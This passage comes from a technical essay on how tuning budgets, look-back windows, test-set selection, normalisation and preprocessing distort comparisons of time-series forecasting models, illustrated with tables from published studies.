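| Shared settings | One set of values for all models | Cheap, and isolates the architecture | The values may suit some models better than others |
| Original settings | Each model's own paper or code | Chosen by people who knew the model | Tuning effort varies, and new datasets have no original settings |
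| Short list | A few candidates per model; up to eight in the TFB benchmark | Affordable on many datasets | Results depend on who wrote the list |
| Full search | Dozens of trials per model and dataset | Brings each model closer to its best | Expensive, and results depend on the ranges |

A serious argument for shared settings is that if two networks differ in only one component, that component must be responsible for any systematic difference in their errors. A separate search for each network introduces other differences, such as width and learning rate, and researchers can no longer tell which of them mattered. For this reason, the TimesNet paper gave its models the same input length, and even the same input and output layers. Shared settings also prevent one model from getting a larger search than another, because every model gets one trial.

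However, one trial at a common setting is fair only if that setting suits every model about equally well. DLinear's developers had reported that it underfits with fewer than 336 past steps, so a shared input length of 96 put it at a known disadvantage. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* cites the TimesNet paper as an example of uneven tuning, while Brigato and colleagues describe its set-up as a failed attempt at fairness. Both descriptions can be right, because identical settings can still suit some models better than others.

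The choice between shared settings and separate tuning should depend on the claim. Shared settings suit an experiment that removes or replaces one component of a network. To support a claim that a new model forecasts better than existing ones, every model needs to be tuned, because a user who wanted good forecasts from DLinear would not leave it at a setting where it underfits.

### Searching for every model

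Brigato and colleagues ran such a search in the 2025 version of their study. They gave each of the five models 40 trials on each of the 14 datasets, chose settings by validation loss, and trained each chosen setting with three seeds. That makes 2,800 networks for the search and 840 for the final runs at four horizons, which fits their total of more than 3,500. By this arithmetic, they ran one search for each model and dataset to cover all four horizons, whereas Choi and colleagues searched each horizon separately for MARO.

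Each of the five models had the lowest average MSE on at least one dataset, so none won consistently. DLinear, the simplest, led on five datasets, counting one tie with TimeMixer, but had the worst average rank, 3.21. PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer each had an average rank of 2.93, and TimeMixer had 3.00. A model that won on every dataset would have an average rank of 1, and five equally accurate models would each average about 3.

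The 2026 journal version is the stronger evidence because it covers eight models and about 5,000 networks. Brigato and colleagues added baselines from the most active architecture families to this version and reached the same conclusion. They recommend reproducible hyperparameter searches alongside statistical tests.

A search can also be unreliable, so Brigato and colleagues repeated theirs for some of the models and datasets in the 2025 version. The two searches mostly led to nearly the same error, with a few exceptions such as PatchTST on BeijingAir. There, PatchTST's three final networks at a horizon of 96 averaged an MSE of 1.67, although the best scored 0.52. Reporting only the best seed would hide this failure and add another best-of-*n* effect, with *n* = 3, so they report both the average and the best.

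A larger search might have found a winner. TimeMixer's average on the ETT datasets was 0.349, about 5% above its published 0.333, though the set-ups differ slightly. Brigato and colleagues accept that their results may not be optimal, but argue that this supports their case because it shows how easily small changes in the set-up alter a ranking. That is a good answer to anyone who claims a clear lead from one table, but it doesn't prove that the models are equally good, since a model that is hard to tune could need 400 trials to perform well.

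### When equal trials are unequal

Brigato and colleagues gave every model 40 search trials, but the share of possible settings those trials could cover varied by model. Most models had 384 possible combinations of input length, learning rate, depth and width. TimeMixer had only 192, because its larger versions needed more than 49 GB of GPU memory. Brigato and colleagues think this made little difference, since the original search for TimeMixer had settled on values within the reduced ranges. DLinear, a pair of linear layers with no depth or width to vary, had only 16 combinations of input length and learning rate. Forty trials can cover all 16, but only about a tenth of PatchTST's 384.

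The lowest error a search finds depends on how much the error varies across settings, as well as on how many settings are tried. Suppose two models have the same mean MSE of 0.300, but the standard deviation across settings is 0.010 for the first and 0.020 for the second. Their expected errors are equal after one trial, but after 40 trials each, their expected lowest errors are 0.278 and 0.257. The second model can forecast better, but only for users able to run a similar search. If the more sensitive model also had a higher mean, 10 or 20 trials might favor a different model than 40 would.

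Search ranges can reflect earlier work. *STeP-TS* (2026), which presents a forecasting network built on temporal filters, searched input lengths only between 520 and 720 steps. It used separate fixed values for the Traffic dataset, including a largest filter of 10 steps instead of 160, 70 rounds of training instead of 30 and a different loss function. Such choices may come from knowledge of the data or from preliminary runs. Any such runs belong in the tuning budget, because a new baseline searched over wide, untested ranges lacks that head start.

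Trials also differ in how long they take. Baczek and colleagues therefore fix the budget in hours of computing on the same machine, and require the same software framework and search method for every model. This is closer to the choice a user faces, but it favours fast models. Ten hours allow 40 trials of a network that trains in 15 minutes and five trials of one that takes two hours. If both have the error distribution from the first example, the fast network will appear about 3.5% better only because it had more trials.

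No single tuning budget is neutral, so a paper should at least state the number of trials, the search ranges and the computing time for every method in its table, including the baselines. More tuning doesn't guarantee the best result. Madhusudhanan and colleagues evaluated 1,620 settings with three seeds each on each of their 20 datasets, but TBATS, a classical statistical method, still had a lower MASE than their networks on 13 of them.

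### Choosing settings on the test data

All of this assumes that researchers choose settings by validation error. Sun, Wu and Boning (2025), in *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need*, write that forecasting researchers often "peek" at the test set to choose hyperparameters instead. Test data for the usual datasets are public, so nothing prevents this. Nobody making real forecasts could choose a model this way, because the test period stands for a future that hasn't happened yet.

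Adding the correlation *ρ* between validation and test errors to the calculation above shows the effect of tuning on test data. If the errors are jointly normal across settings, tuning on validation data lowers the test error by *ρ c(n) s* on average, while tuning on test data lowers the reported error by *c(n) s*. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same 40 trials, the error is 0.289 after tuning on validation data and 0.278 after tuning on test data. The gap widens as the correlation weakens.

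Validation performance can be a weak guide to test performance in forecasting, because the two sets come from different times. Sun and colleagues give the example of someone who uses 2020 to choose an influenza model for 2021. Because 2020 was so unusual, the chosen model may do badly. They recommend cross-validation that respects time order. It divides the training data into consecutive blocks and validates on each block in turn after training only on earlier ones, so the choice doesn't depend on a single period.

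For their main table, Sun and colleagues chose each model's look-back window by its test error, a common practice that they disclose. They chose from four or five candidates per dataset, both for their own simple network and for its two rivals, DUET and iTransformer, and they discuss cross-validated results separately. Their network had the lowest MSE in 19 of 28 cases. Using test error to choose among so few candidates for every model is much less harmful than doing so only for the new model, though it still helps a model whose error varies more with the window.

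Reporting the error on the validation set used for tuning tends to overstate a model's accuracy. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) explains that this error has a look-ahead bias, because the search has already picked the settings that happened to do well in that period. An unbiased estimate requires freezing the settings and testing them on a new period. *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026) does this for a university building. The study scores every candidate setting on the same 90 days from November to February, then keeps the winners fixed for 57 test days, even where it refits a model's weights daily. The same procedure applies to the pretrained forecaster TimesFM, because its context length still has to be chosen. The study selected 672 hours, or four weeks.

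The clearest measurement of how unequal budgets distort results comes from outside forecasting. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited Orcetra, their own tool for automatically selecting models for tabular data. It had beaten two established tools on 57.1% of 513 datasets. But Orcetra had chosen its models on the test data and used a median of 120 seconds per dataset, despite a 60-second limit, while the other two tools took 62 and 70. When Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults on a subset of the datasets, Orcetra's win rate there fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Selecting models on the test data accounted for only 4.8 percentage points of the drop, and unequal computing time accounted for most of the rest.

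Searching on the test data raised Orcetra's reported accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points, about a fifth of what a standard formula predicted. The formula assumes that the noise in each candidate's score is independent, but all candidates are scored on the same test rows, so much of the noise affects them equally and cancels when they are compared. Forecasting models also share test windows, so the same cancellation should limit the bias. However, a test period can differ systematically from the validation period, and a search on the test data will fit that difference as well as the noise. The result from tabular data is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in forecasting.

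Software can make both faults harder to commit. *TSFLab* (2026) describes a workbench for forecasting research in which every attempt counts against a preset budget. The workbench scores models on the validation data during a search unless the researcher overrides that default.

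## How much history each model receives

Unlike most hyperparameters, the look-back window determines how much information a model receives. Many papers give every model 96 steps, as the Informer paper did. That covers four days in hourly data, one day in the 15-minute ETT sets, and 16 hours in Weather, which has a reading every ten minutes.

Traffic has a weekly cycle of 168 hours, which doesn't fit into 96 hourly steps. Ait Yahia and colleagues averaged the released results of CycleNet, a small network that stores a repeating cycle. Its MSE on Traffic falls from 0.486 with 96 steps to 0.421 with 336 and 0.406 with 720. That total drop of 0.080 is larger than the spread among six models in the PhaseFormer paper, which score between 0.386 and 0.418 with 720 steps each. SparseTSF gets most of its improvement on Traffic between 96 and 192 steps, when the window first covers a whole week. Its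 MSE drops from 0.635 to 0.467 over that range, then more slowly to 0.405 with 720 steps.

A longer window can also increase the error. On ETTh1, CycleNet's MSE is 0.433 with 96 steps, 0.416 with 336 and 0.430 with 720. One likely reason is that a longer window gives the model more parameters to learn. For a plain linear model at a horizon of 96, lengthening the window from 96 to 720 steps raises the number of parameters from 9,312 to 69,216, while the number of training examples in ETTh1 falls by about 7%.

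### Why 96 steps favour some designs

Channel-separate models forecast each channel only from its own past, so they can get more information only from a longer window. Channel-mixing models also use the recent values of other channels and may therefore need less history. A longer window also carries a greater risk of overfitting for them, because each extra step adds one input per channel. On Traffic, going from 96 to 336 steps adds 240 inputs for a channel-separate model and almost 207,000 for a channel-mixing one. Sun and colleagues found that adding a simple channel-mixing layer to their network could more than double its MSE on Traffic, and that this overfitting grew worse with longer windows.

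A common window of 96 steps therefore tends to put channel-separate models at a disadvantage, as it did DLinear under shared settings. Sun and colleagues illustrate the problem with a wave that repeats every 100 steps. A linear model with a 100-step window can forecast it perfectly by copying the value from one period earlier, but with only three steps a non-linear model might do better. (The argument needs an irregular wave. They describe a sine wave, which a linear model can continue from just two values.)

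### Tuning the window for each model

Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, tuned the window as a hyperparameter for each model. They report retuning all the other hyperparameters for every window. They ran 20 trials for each combination of model, dataset and horizon, and used validation error to choose among windows of 96, 192, 336, 512 and 720 steps. If the 20 trials covered all five lengths, each length got about four, which is few for a search that also varied the learning rate, width, dropout and number of layers.

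The best window depended on the model's design and the data's sampling rate. Channel-separate models did best with 96 steps in only 11% of cases, and mostly did best with 336 or 720. Channel-mixing models did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55% of cases. Windows of around 96 steps, or four days, typically worked best on the hourly ETT sets, while the 15-minute sets typically needed more than 336 steps, or three and a half days.

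Changing the input window can also reverse the ranking of two channel-mixing models. On Weather, at a horizon of 96, Crossformer was ahead of TimeMixer with 96 input steps and behind it with 336. This result covers only one dataset and one horizon, and the published tables don't show which model is better on Weather after tuning. Crossformer averages 0.296 over the four horizons, while TimeMixer averages 0.246 in the main table and 0.318 in its separate results in the appendix.

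### What the standard datasets can't test

Abdelmalak and colleagues also built a channel-separate and a channel-mixing version of each of four models. For example, they made Crossformer channel-separate by removing the stage that combines channels. They compared the two versions on seven standard datasets (the four ETT sets, Weather, Electricity and Traffic) and on six datasets simulated from differential equations, such as the motion of a double pendulum. These are the numbers of datasets on which each version had the lower average MSE:

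| Model | Standard: separate | Standard: mixing | Simulated: separate | Simulated: mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| TSMixer | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Crossformer | 4 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| TimeMixer | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 7 | 6 | 18 |

The standard total contains a small error. The MSEs in the paper's main table give five wins to one version of TimeMixer and two to the other, which makes the total 22 to 6. Three of these wins, all on Traffic, occurred because the other version ran out of memory. Without them the count is 21 to 4. Some results also come from the TimeMixer paper instead of the new search. One copied result, an MSE of 0.495 for the channel-mixing Crossformer on Weather at a horizon of 336, is far above that version's errors at 192 (0.193) and 720 (0.342) and largely explains why it lost on Weather. None of these problems reverses the overall result.

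The contrast suggests that channels in the standard datasets contain little useful information about one another. Abdelmalak and colleagues checked this with Granger causality tests, which measure how much a linear forecast of one channel improves when it also uses another channel's past. The test statistic is close to 1 if the improvement is no greater than chance would produce. With 96 past steps, it averaged 1.40 on the standard datasets and 88.5 on the simulated ones. They used only the first 1,000 steps of each dataset, about six weeks of hourly data, so the test could miss slower dependencies.

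A benchmark table based on these seven datasets is therefore weak evidence of how well a model combines channels, because a channel-mixing model may lose simply because there is little to combine. The simulated datasets are not neutral either, since Abdelmalak and colleagues chose them for their mathematically linked variables and chaotic behaviour.

In *Channel-Dependent State Space Model for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same candidate windows and chose among them by validation loss. Removing the channel-mixing step from their network, Chameleon, raised its MSE by 26.6% on PEMS08, which records traffic flow at highway sensors in California. The increase was only 2.3% on Traffic, 0.55% on ETTh2 and 0.04% on ETTm2. Wu and colleagues chose PEMS08 for its strong links between sensors, so it isn't typical, but the result shows that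 channel mixing can matter on real data.

Many published tables combine a 96-step window, which tends to favour channel-mixing models, with weakly linked datasets, which favour channel-separate ones. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out.

### Cutting pretrained forecasters to 512 steps

Pretrained forecasters often accept thousands of past steps, and users can change the context length without retraining. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) varied this length to measure its effect on four open models from the GIFT-Eval leaderboard. They ran each model twice, once with the length documented in its GIFT-Eval reference notebook and once with only the last 512 steps.

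The experiment covered 70 of GIFT-Eval's 97 configurations, each of which is one dataset at one sampling frequency and horizon. Sikder and Pillutla included every configuration whose median series had at least 1,024 steps. They fixed their estimate and tests before running any model. The measure was the average proportional change in MASE:

$$\text{change}=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{70}\sum_{i=1}^{70}\ln\frac{\mathrm{MASE}_i(512\text{ steps})}{\mathrm{MASE}_i(\text{documented length})}\right)-1$$

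A positive change means that the shorter history made the forecasts worse. The results were:

| Model | Documented length (steps) | Change in error at 512 steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | up to 15,360 | +15.3% | +4.1% to +32.6% |
| Toto | up to 4,096 | +15.3% | +4.0% to +27.1% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4,000 | +6.2% | +1.6% to +10.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 2,048 | +2.7% | −0.9% to +6.2% |

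The first three intervals lie entirely above zero, and these effects remain statistically significant after a correction for testing four models. The interval for Chronos-Bolt includes zero, so the experiment did not establish an effect for that model. For TimesFM-2.5 and Toto, the error rose on 64 of the 70 configurations.

The errors of GIFT-Eval's displayed top ten span 11.8% from lowest to highest on the same configurations. The estimated effects for TimesFM-2.5 and Toto are larger, but both intervals run from near 4% to far above 11.8%, so the experiment doesn't show whether the true effects are larger or smaller than that span. For example, the data are compatible with a true effect of 5%, less than half the span.

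The intervals are wide because the 70 configurations come from only 14 independent data sources, and the effect varies between them. Leaving out a single source lowers the estimate to 6.7% for TimesFM-2.5 and 9.3% for Toto. Having so few independent sources also limits GIFT-Eval's resolution in general.

Newer models may depend even more on long histories. On a subset of 12 configurations, the error rose by 31.8% for TimesFM-3 and 28.9% for Timestral-209M, compared with 22.2% for TimesFM-2.5. With so few configurations, these figures are less certain than the main results. The experiment shows that a developer who ran a model with 512 steps could noticeably worsen its score, and that readers could not find the reason in the published score files. It doesn't show that any leaderboard entry was run this way.

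### A common window or a tuned one?

Giving every model the same input window measures how well each one uses a fixed amount of history. This suits experiments on a single component and users who have little history, such as the operator of a newly installed electricity meter, but the ranking may hold only for that window length. Tuning the window for each model measures how accurate each can be when plenty of history is available, which is the more common situation. A model that wins under this policy because it can use longer inputs offers users a real advantage, although the table won't show that longer inputs were the reason.

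Tuning a model's window by trying five options takes at least five times as many training runs if the model is trained on each dataset, and validation data may point to the wrong window. When Sun and colleagues chose windows by validation error instead of test error, iTransformer's MSE on ETTh1 at a horizon of 720 rose from 0.516 to 0.733. Their own network's error stayed at 0.436, and its number of first places rose from 19 to 24 out of 28. A tuned comparison therefore partly measures how easy it is to find a good window for each model, which is reasonable because users also have to choose a window without seeing the future.

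It may not be possible to give all pretrained forecasters the same length of history. *FlexCast* (2026) gives two models 3,072 steps but gives Sundial 2,880, the most it supports. *Kairos* (2025) gives pretrained models 2,048 steps, or the length at which they perform best if they can't process that many. Even an input that a model accepts can be too long. In *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025), forecasts of building occupancy improved as the history grew to 480 steps. But TimesFM's error rose sharply at 1,920 steps, probably because the version tested was pretrained on histories of at most 512 steps.

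*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the horizon fixed and varies the context length to find where more history stops helping. The resulting curve is more informative than a result at any single context length.

Papers can also report results with both tuned and fixed windows. *PHAT* (2026), which introduces a forecasting network, tunes the window in its main experiments and adds a comparison with fixed windows. It concludes that its model still performs best. However, with fixed windows, TimeMixer has a lower MSE than PHAT on ILI (2.015 compared with 2.062), while PHAT has the lower MSE on ETTh1 (0.375 compared with 0.378). Ait Yahia and colleagues recommend reporting results both at a common length, such as 720 steps, and at the best of 96, 336 and 720 for each model.

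Comparing the models at several window lengths is the best solution when researchers have the resources, because readers can see whether a lead depends on the window. If a paper has room for only one comparison, researchers who claim greater accuracy should tune the window as they would other hyperparameters, with the same candidates for every model.

### Length requested and length received

A stated context length is often only an upper limit, because the model receives less if the series is too short or the code truncates the input. Sikder and Pillutla examined 48 runs of the four models at their documented lengths and found that 13 received less history than documented at the median test window. On a dataset of daily US births, Chronos-Bolt, Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5 each received 983 steps, less than half the shortest of their documented lengths. On m4_daily, Toto received 79 steps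 both in the run at its documented length and in the run nominally at 512, so comparing the two can't reveal any effect of history.

A model's own description may not show how much history it receives either. The released version of Moirai-2.0 has a stated maximum of 512 steps, but GIFT-Eval's notebook passes it 4,000. On the 12-configuration subset, forecasts from the two settings differed by a median of 3.7%, so the extra history evidently affected them.

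A table should therefore record both the history length requested and the length received. Because the length received can vary between test windows, Sikder and Pillutla propose reporting its median and minimum. The evaluation software can collect these numbers automatically.

For models trained on each dataset, a paper can list the input window used for each result, the candidate windows, and how the researchers chose among them. Listing one window per model isn't always enough, because some models, such as MARO, may use a different window at each horizon.

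## Differences in scaling and preprocessing

Forecasting papers use the word normalisation for three operations. Data scaling, such as standardising each channel, happens before training and sets the unit of the errors in a table. Instance normalisation happens inside the model and changes the forecasts. Error scaling happens after testing, when researchers divide each error by the error of a simple forecast to average across datasets. Two papers can differ in any of these and still report results that look comparable.

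### The divisor behind a standardised error

If a forecast of electricity demand is wrong by 5 units at every step, dividing the error by a standard deviation of 10 gives a standardised error of 0.5 and an MSE of 0.25. Dividing by a standard deviation of 12.5 instead gives a standardised error of 0.4 and an MSE of 0.16, which is 36% lower for the same forecasts.

The standard deviation used to scale a dataset can vary with the period it is calculated over. Most researchers use the training period, but *Time Series Continuous Modeling for Imputation and Forecasting with Implicit Neural Representations* (2023) standardises each series over its whole length, including the test period. If the test period is more variable than the training period, this raises the standard deviation and lowers the published error. It also gives the model's inputs a little information about the future, but only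 through the mean and standard deviation of each series.

Min-max scaling, which maps a channel's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1, changes the unit much more. If the channel in the example ranges over 50 units, the same forecasts have an MSE of 0.01. In the BasicTS+ paper, *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that most studies standardise but some use min-max scaling. They compare traffic errors in the original units, so the choice of scaling there affects how well a model trains but not the unit of its error.

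On a single channel, an unusual divisor does not change the ranking if the same code computes every column, because all the models share that divisor. It becomes a problem when researchers copy baseline results from a paper that used a different divisor.

### Standardised or original units?

The choice of unit also decides how much each channel counts. With *C* channels, the two averages are

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{standardised}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_c}{\sigma_c^{2}},\qquad \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{original}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathrm{MSE}_c$$

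where MSE*c* is the error of channel *c* in original units and *σc* is the channel's standard deviation. Suppose one channel has a standard deviation of 100 and another of 1, and a model's squared error is a quarter of the variance in both. Each channel contributes half of the standardised MSE, but the larger one contributes 99.99% of the MSE in original units.

This can change a ranking. Shao and colleagues measured four models on ETTh1 both ways:

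| Model | MAE, standardised | MAE, original units |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | **0.426** | **1.60** |
| Crossformer | 0.456 | 1.83 |
| FEDformer | 0.460 | 1.71 |
| Autoformer | 0.483 | 1.74 |

Crossformer ranks second on the standardised scale and last in original units, presumably because its errors are relatively large on the channels with the largest values.

Standardised errors and errors in original units can't be compared in the same table. A reader could convert a single channel's standardised MSE to original units by multiplying it by that channel's variance, but converting an average over several channels requires the error of every channel, which papers rarely report.

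Papers that use original units don't always report errors on the same scale either. *Dish-TS* (2023) and *IN-Flow* (2024), which both propose ways to handle shifts in a series, report errors on unscaled data so that the errors reflect those shifts directly. Both then multiply the errors by powers of ten to make them readable. For the MSE on Electricity, the factor is 10⁻⁸ in the multivariate results of *Dish-TS* and 10⁻⁴ in *IN-Flow*, so the same error would look 10,000 times larger in *IN-Flow*. Both papers state their factors, but a reader who compared only the tables would miss them.

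Shao and colleagues prefer original units because standardised errors can look deceptively low. *Dualformer* (2026) makes the same argument and reports both kinds of error on four datasets. The argument is only partly convincing, because a reader who knows that a standardised MSE of 0.43 means 43% of the training variance won't think it low. Original units are easy to interpret when all channels measure the same thing, as in Electricity and Traffic. In the ETT sets, however, an average in original units adds degrees of oil temperature to units of electrical load.

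Shao and colleagues recommend the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the true value, but they left it out of their long-term experiments because the usual datasets contain many zeros. They kept a weighted version that divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the absolute true values. This divisor is the same for every model on a dataset, so the weighted version ranks models in the same order as the MAE in original units.

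### Instance normalisation

The level and spread of a series often drift, so the test period can look unlike anything in the training data. Instance normalisation removes this difference from each input window and restores it afterwards. Ait Yahia and colleagues give the usual formula:

$$\tilde{x}=\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)},\qquad \hat{y}=\sigma(x)\,f(\tilde{x})+\mu(x)$$

Here *x* is one channel's input window, *μ(x)* and *σ(x)* are the window's mean and standard deviation, and *f* is the network. If demand in the window averages 500 with a standard deviation of 50, and the network outputs 0.4, the forecast is 520. If demand later rises to an average of 600 with the same spread, the same output gives 620, even if the training data contained no such values. The calculation uses only past values, so no future information leaks into the forecast.

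The most common version of instance normalisation is reversible instance normalisation (RevIN). Some models, such as SparseTSF, subtract only the mean. According to Ait Yahia and colleagues, the SparseTSF paper reports that subtracting the mean matters on ETTh1 and ETTh2 but has little effect on Electricity and Traffic.

*ProbTS* (2023), a benchmark of point and probabilistic forecasts, includes a test of several models with and without RevIN. These are the normalised MAEs on ETTh1 at a horizon of 720:

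| Model | Without normalisation | With RevIN |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.4446 | 0.3878 |
| PatchTST | 0.4648 | 0.3909 |
| iTransformer | 0.5172 | 0.3902 |
| GRU NVP | 0.7305 | 0.4409 |

Without normalisation, iTransformer's error is 16% higher than DLinear's, but with RevIN the top three models are within 1% of one another. GRU NVP, a recurrent network, has by far the highest error in both columns. However, its error with RevIN is lower than the other three models' errors without it, so it would rank first in a table where only GRU NVP used RevIN.

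A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Holistic Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke published forecasting models into interchangeable components and tested about 136 combinations per horizon on 13 datasets. They attribute 63.0% of the explained variance in error to the choice of normalisation and only 8.0% to the network architecture. But one of the four normalisation options was no normalisation, and most of the 63% probably reflects how badly that option did. RevIN and its closest rival reduced the error by almost the same amount. The result is a strong reason not to compare a normalised model with an unnormalised one, but it is much less relevant to a table in which every model uses some form of instance normalisation.

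Pretrained forecasters depend on normalisation even more, because their training data mix series of very different sizes. Ahmed, Krompass and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization*, pretrained small versions of four such models with six kinds of normalisation and with none, then tested each model on datasets left out of its training. The average MASE was 9.38 without normalisation and 1.02 with RevIN. LightGTS improved most, from 19.82 to 1.11. It trains on squared errors, so without normalisation the series with the largest values dominate its training.

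The models' ranking also changed. Without normalisation, Moirai had the lowest error (3.00) and Chronos was third (11.31). With RevIN, Chronos was first (0.85) and Moirai third (1.09). Ahmed and colleagues designed the experiment to compare normalisations within each model, so these rankings don't establish which model is best.

### Choosing preprocessing for each series

Many other transformations can make a series easier to forecast. Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models*, tested 11 models with 16 preprocessing pipelines on about 29,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition. The pipelines are all the combinations of four optional steps:

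- a Box-Cox transformation, which evens out the spread of a series;
- first differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous step;
- seasonal differencing, which uses the change since the previous season;
- standardisation.

Choosing the best pipeline for each series reduced the error by an average of 27% for exponential smoothing (ETS), a classical method, and 87% for Informer, with the other models in between. However, Galindo Padilha and colleagues chose the pipelines using the same errors they report. They call this choice an "oracle" and acknowledge that it improves every model by definition. The gains are therefore upper bounds on what a forecaster could achieve without knowing the future. Even if 16 pipelines were equally good, the lowest of their errors would be expected to fall about 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, according to the best-of-*n* formula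 for hyperparameter searches.

Results with one pipeline for all series are more informative. These are the mean MASEs for five of the models:

| Model | No preprocessing | Standardisation only | Best single pipeline | Best pipeline per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 1.44 |
| Chronos-2 (trained on synthetic data) | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.09 | 1.39 |
| PatchTST | 2.77 | 2.66 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
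| MLP (a simple feedforward network) | 31.88 | 4.86 | 2.21 | 1.13 |
| Informer | 106.75 | 5.51 | 2.25 | 1.14 |

The best single pipeline is also chosen using the reported errors, but choosing one of 16 pipelines for all 29,000 series leaves much less room for luck. With standardisation only, as in most benchmarks, Informer's error is about twice PatchTST's. With the best single pipeline for each model, Informer is 9% ahead. PatchTST has built-in instance normalisation, which Informer lacks, and gains little from further preprocessing.

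Galindo Padilha and colleagues call this a structural preprocessing bias, meaning that benchmarks with minimal preprocessing favour models that do their own. The size of the bias depends on how the models are trained. The results above come from networks trained on many series at once. When they trained a separate network for each series, PatchTST kept a small lead, with a best single-pipeline error of 2.26 against Informer's 2.35.

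More preprocessing can make forecasts worse. Combining the Box-Cox transformation with both kinds of differencing gave linear regression a mean MASE of about 10³⁷. Differencing a series that doesn't need it amplifies the noise, and reversing the Box-Cox transformation can then magnify the errors exponentially.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the usual long-term datasets, because about 83% of the series are quarterly, with a horizon of only eight steps, and Galindo Padilha and colleagues kept each model's hyperparameters fixed.

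### Parameters and inputs found only in the code

Some models learn a few extra parameters for each series, such as a separate scale and shift for every electricity customer. Moretti and colleagues found that papers often don't discuss these parameters, so readers can discover them only by examining the code. TimeMixer, for example, has them in its normalisation step, while iTransformer has none. Moretti and colleagues removed them from TimeMixer and added them to iTransformer, with the same hyperparameters on both sides of each comparison. The MSEs at a horizon of 96 were:

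| Dataset | iTransformer without (original) | iTransformer with | TimeMixer without | TimeMixer with (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.154 | 0.139 | 0.180 | 0.151 |
| Weather | 0.170 | 0.154 | 0.178 | 0.164 |
| Traffic | 0.409 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.464 |

In their original forms, TimeMixer beats iTransformer on Electricity and Weather. But iTransformer wins on both datasets if both models have series-specific parameters, or if neither does. A reader who saw only the original results would probably credit TimeMixer's architecture for a lead that comes from these parameters.

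The extra parameters don't always help, and on Traffic they raised iTransformer's error by 6%. They also tie a model to the series it was trained on, because a new series, such as a new customer's, would have no learned values.

Extra inputs cause similar confusion. The original iTransformer receives calendar features such as the time of day, but PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer don't. On Solar, Moretti and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.197 for iTransformer with calendar features, 12% lower than the 0.225 for PatchTST without them. When both models had the features, PatchTST was marginally ahead, at 0.196. When neither had them, iTransformer's MSE was only 2% lower, at 0.221 to PatchTST's 0.225.

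Calendar features reduced DLinear's error on Solar from 0.285 to 0.246 but slightly increased Crossformer's error on Traffic, from 0.540 to 0.548. Moretti and colleagues want every model in a comparison to receive the same inputs, and they propose a model card on which developers would record their input choices.

### Is preprocessing part of the model?

It's reasonable to argue that built-in preprocessing is part of a model and that comparisons shouldn't correct for it. ARIMA includes differencing and would be a different method without it. Someone who uses PatchTST also gets its instance normalisation, and mainly needs to know how accurate the whole model is. Galindo Padilha and colleagues say that the bias they describe doesn't invalidate existing benchmarks.

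Moretti and colleagues discuss a related argument, that fair comparisons of complete models are an efficient way to make progress. The ImageNet benchmark enabled such progress in image recognition, and the M4 competition helped show the value of training one network on many series. Moretti and colleagues reply that these comparisons are brittle, because researchers who don't know which component caused an improvement can't reliably carry it over to new problems.

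Both sides have a point, because papers make different claims. If a paper claims only that its complete model forecasts well, the preprocessing should stay. But most papers that introduce a network attribute its lead to a new architectural idea, and supporting that claim requires baselines with the same preprocessing and inputs. RevIN is easy to add to a baseline because it needs only a simple calculation before and after the network. Series-specific parameters take more work to add, but testing the new model without them would often be enough to show whether they explain its lead.

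### MASE and the naive forecast

Researchers who want to average errors over different datasets need a common scale. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) lists several possible divisors, including the true values, their variability and the error of a benchmark forecast. MASE uses a benchmark forecast:

$$\mathrm{MASE}=\frac{1}{Q}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert y_i-\hat{y}_i\rvert,\qquad Q=\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\lvert y_t-y_{t-m}\rvert$$

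*N* is the number of forecast values, *T* is the number of training steps and *m* is the season length, such as 24 for hourly data with a daily cycle. *Q* is the average error of a seasonal naive forecast on the training data. If *m* is 1, *Q* is the average change from one step to the next. A MASE of 1 means the model's average error on the test data equals *Q*.

The season length, *m*, can have a large effect on MASE. For example, the training series 10, 20, 30, 20, 12, 22, 32, 22 has a cycle of four steps. If *m* is 4, every difference is 2, so *Q* is 2. If *m* is 1, *Q* is about 9.7. A model with an average error of 3 has a MASE of 1.5 in the first case and 0.31 in the second. For hourly data with both daily and weekly cycles, researchers have to choose between an *m* of 24 and 168.

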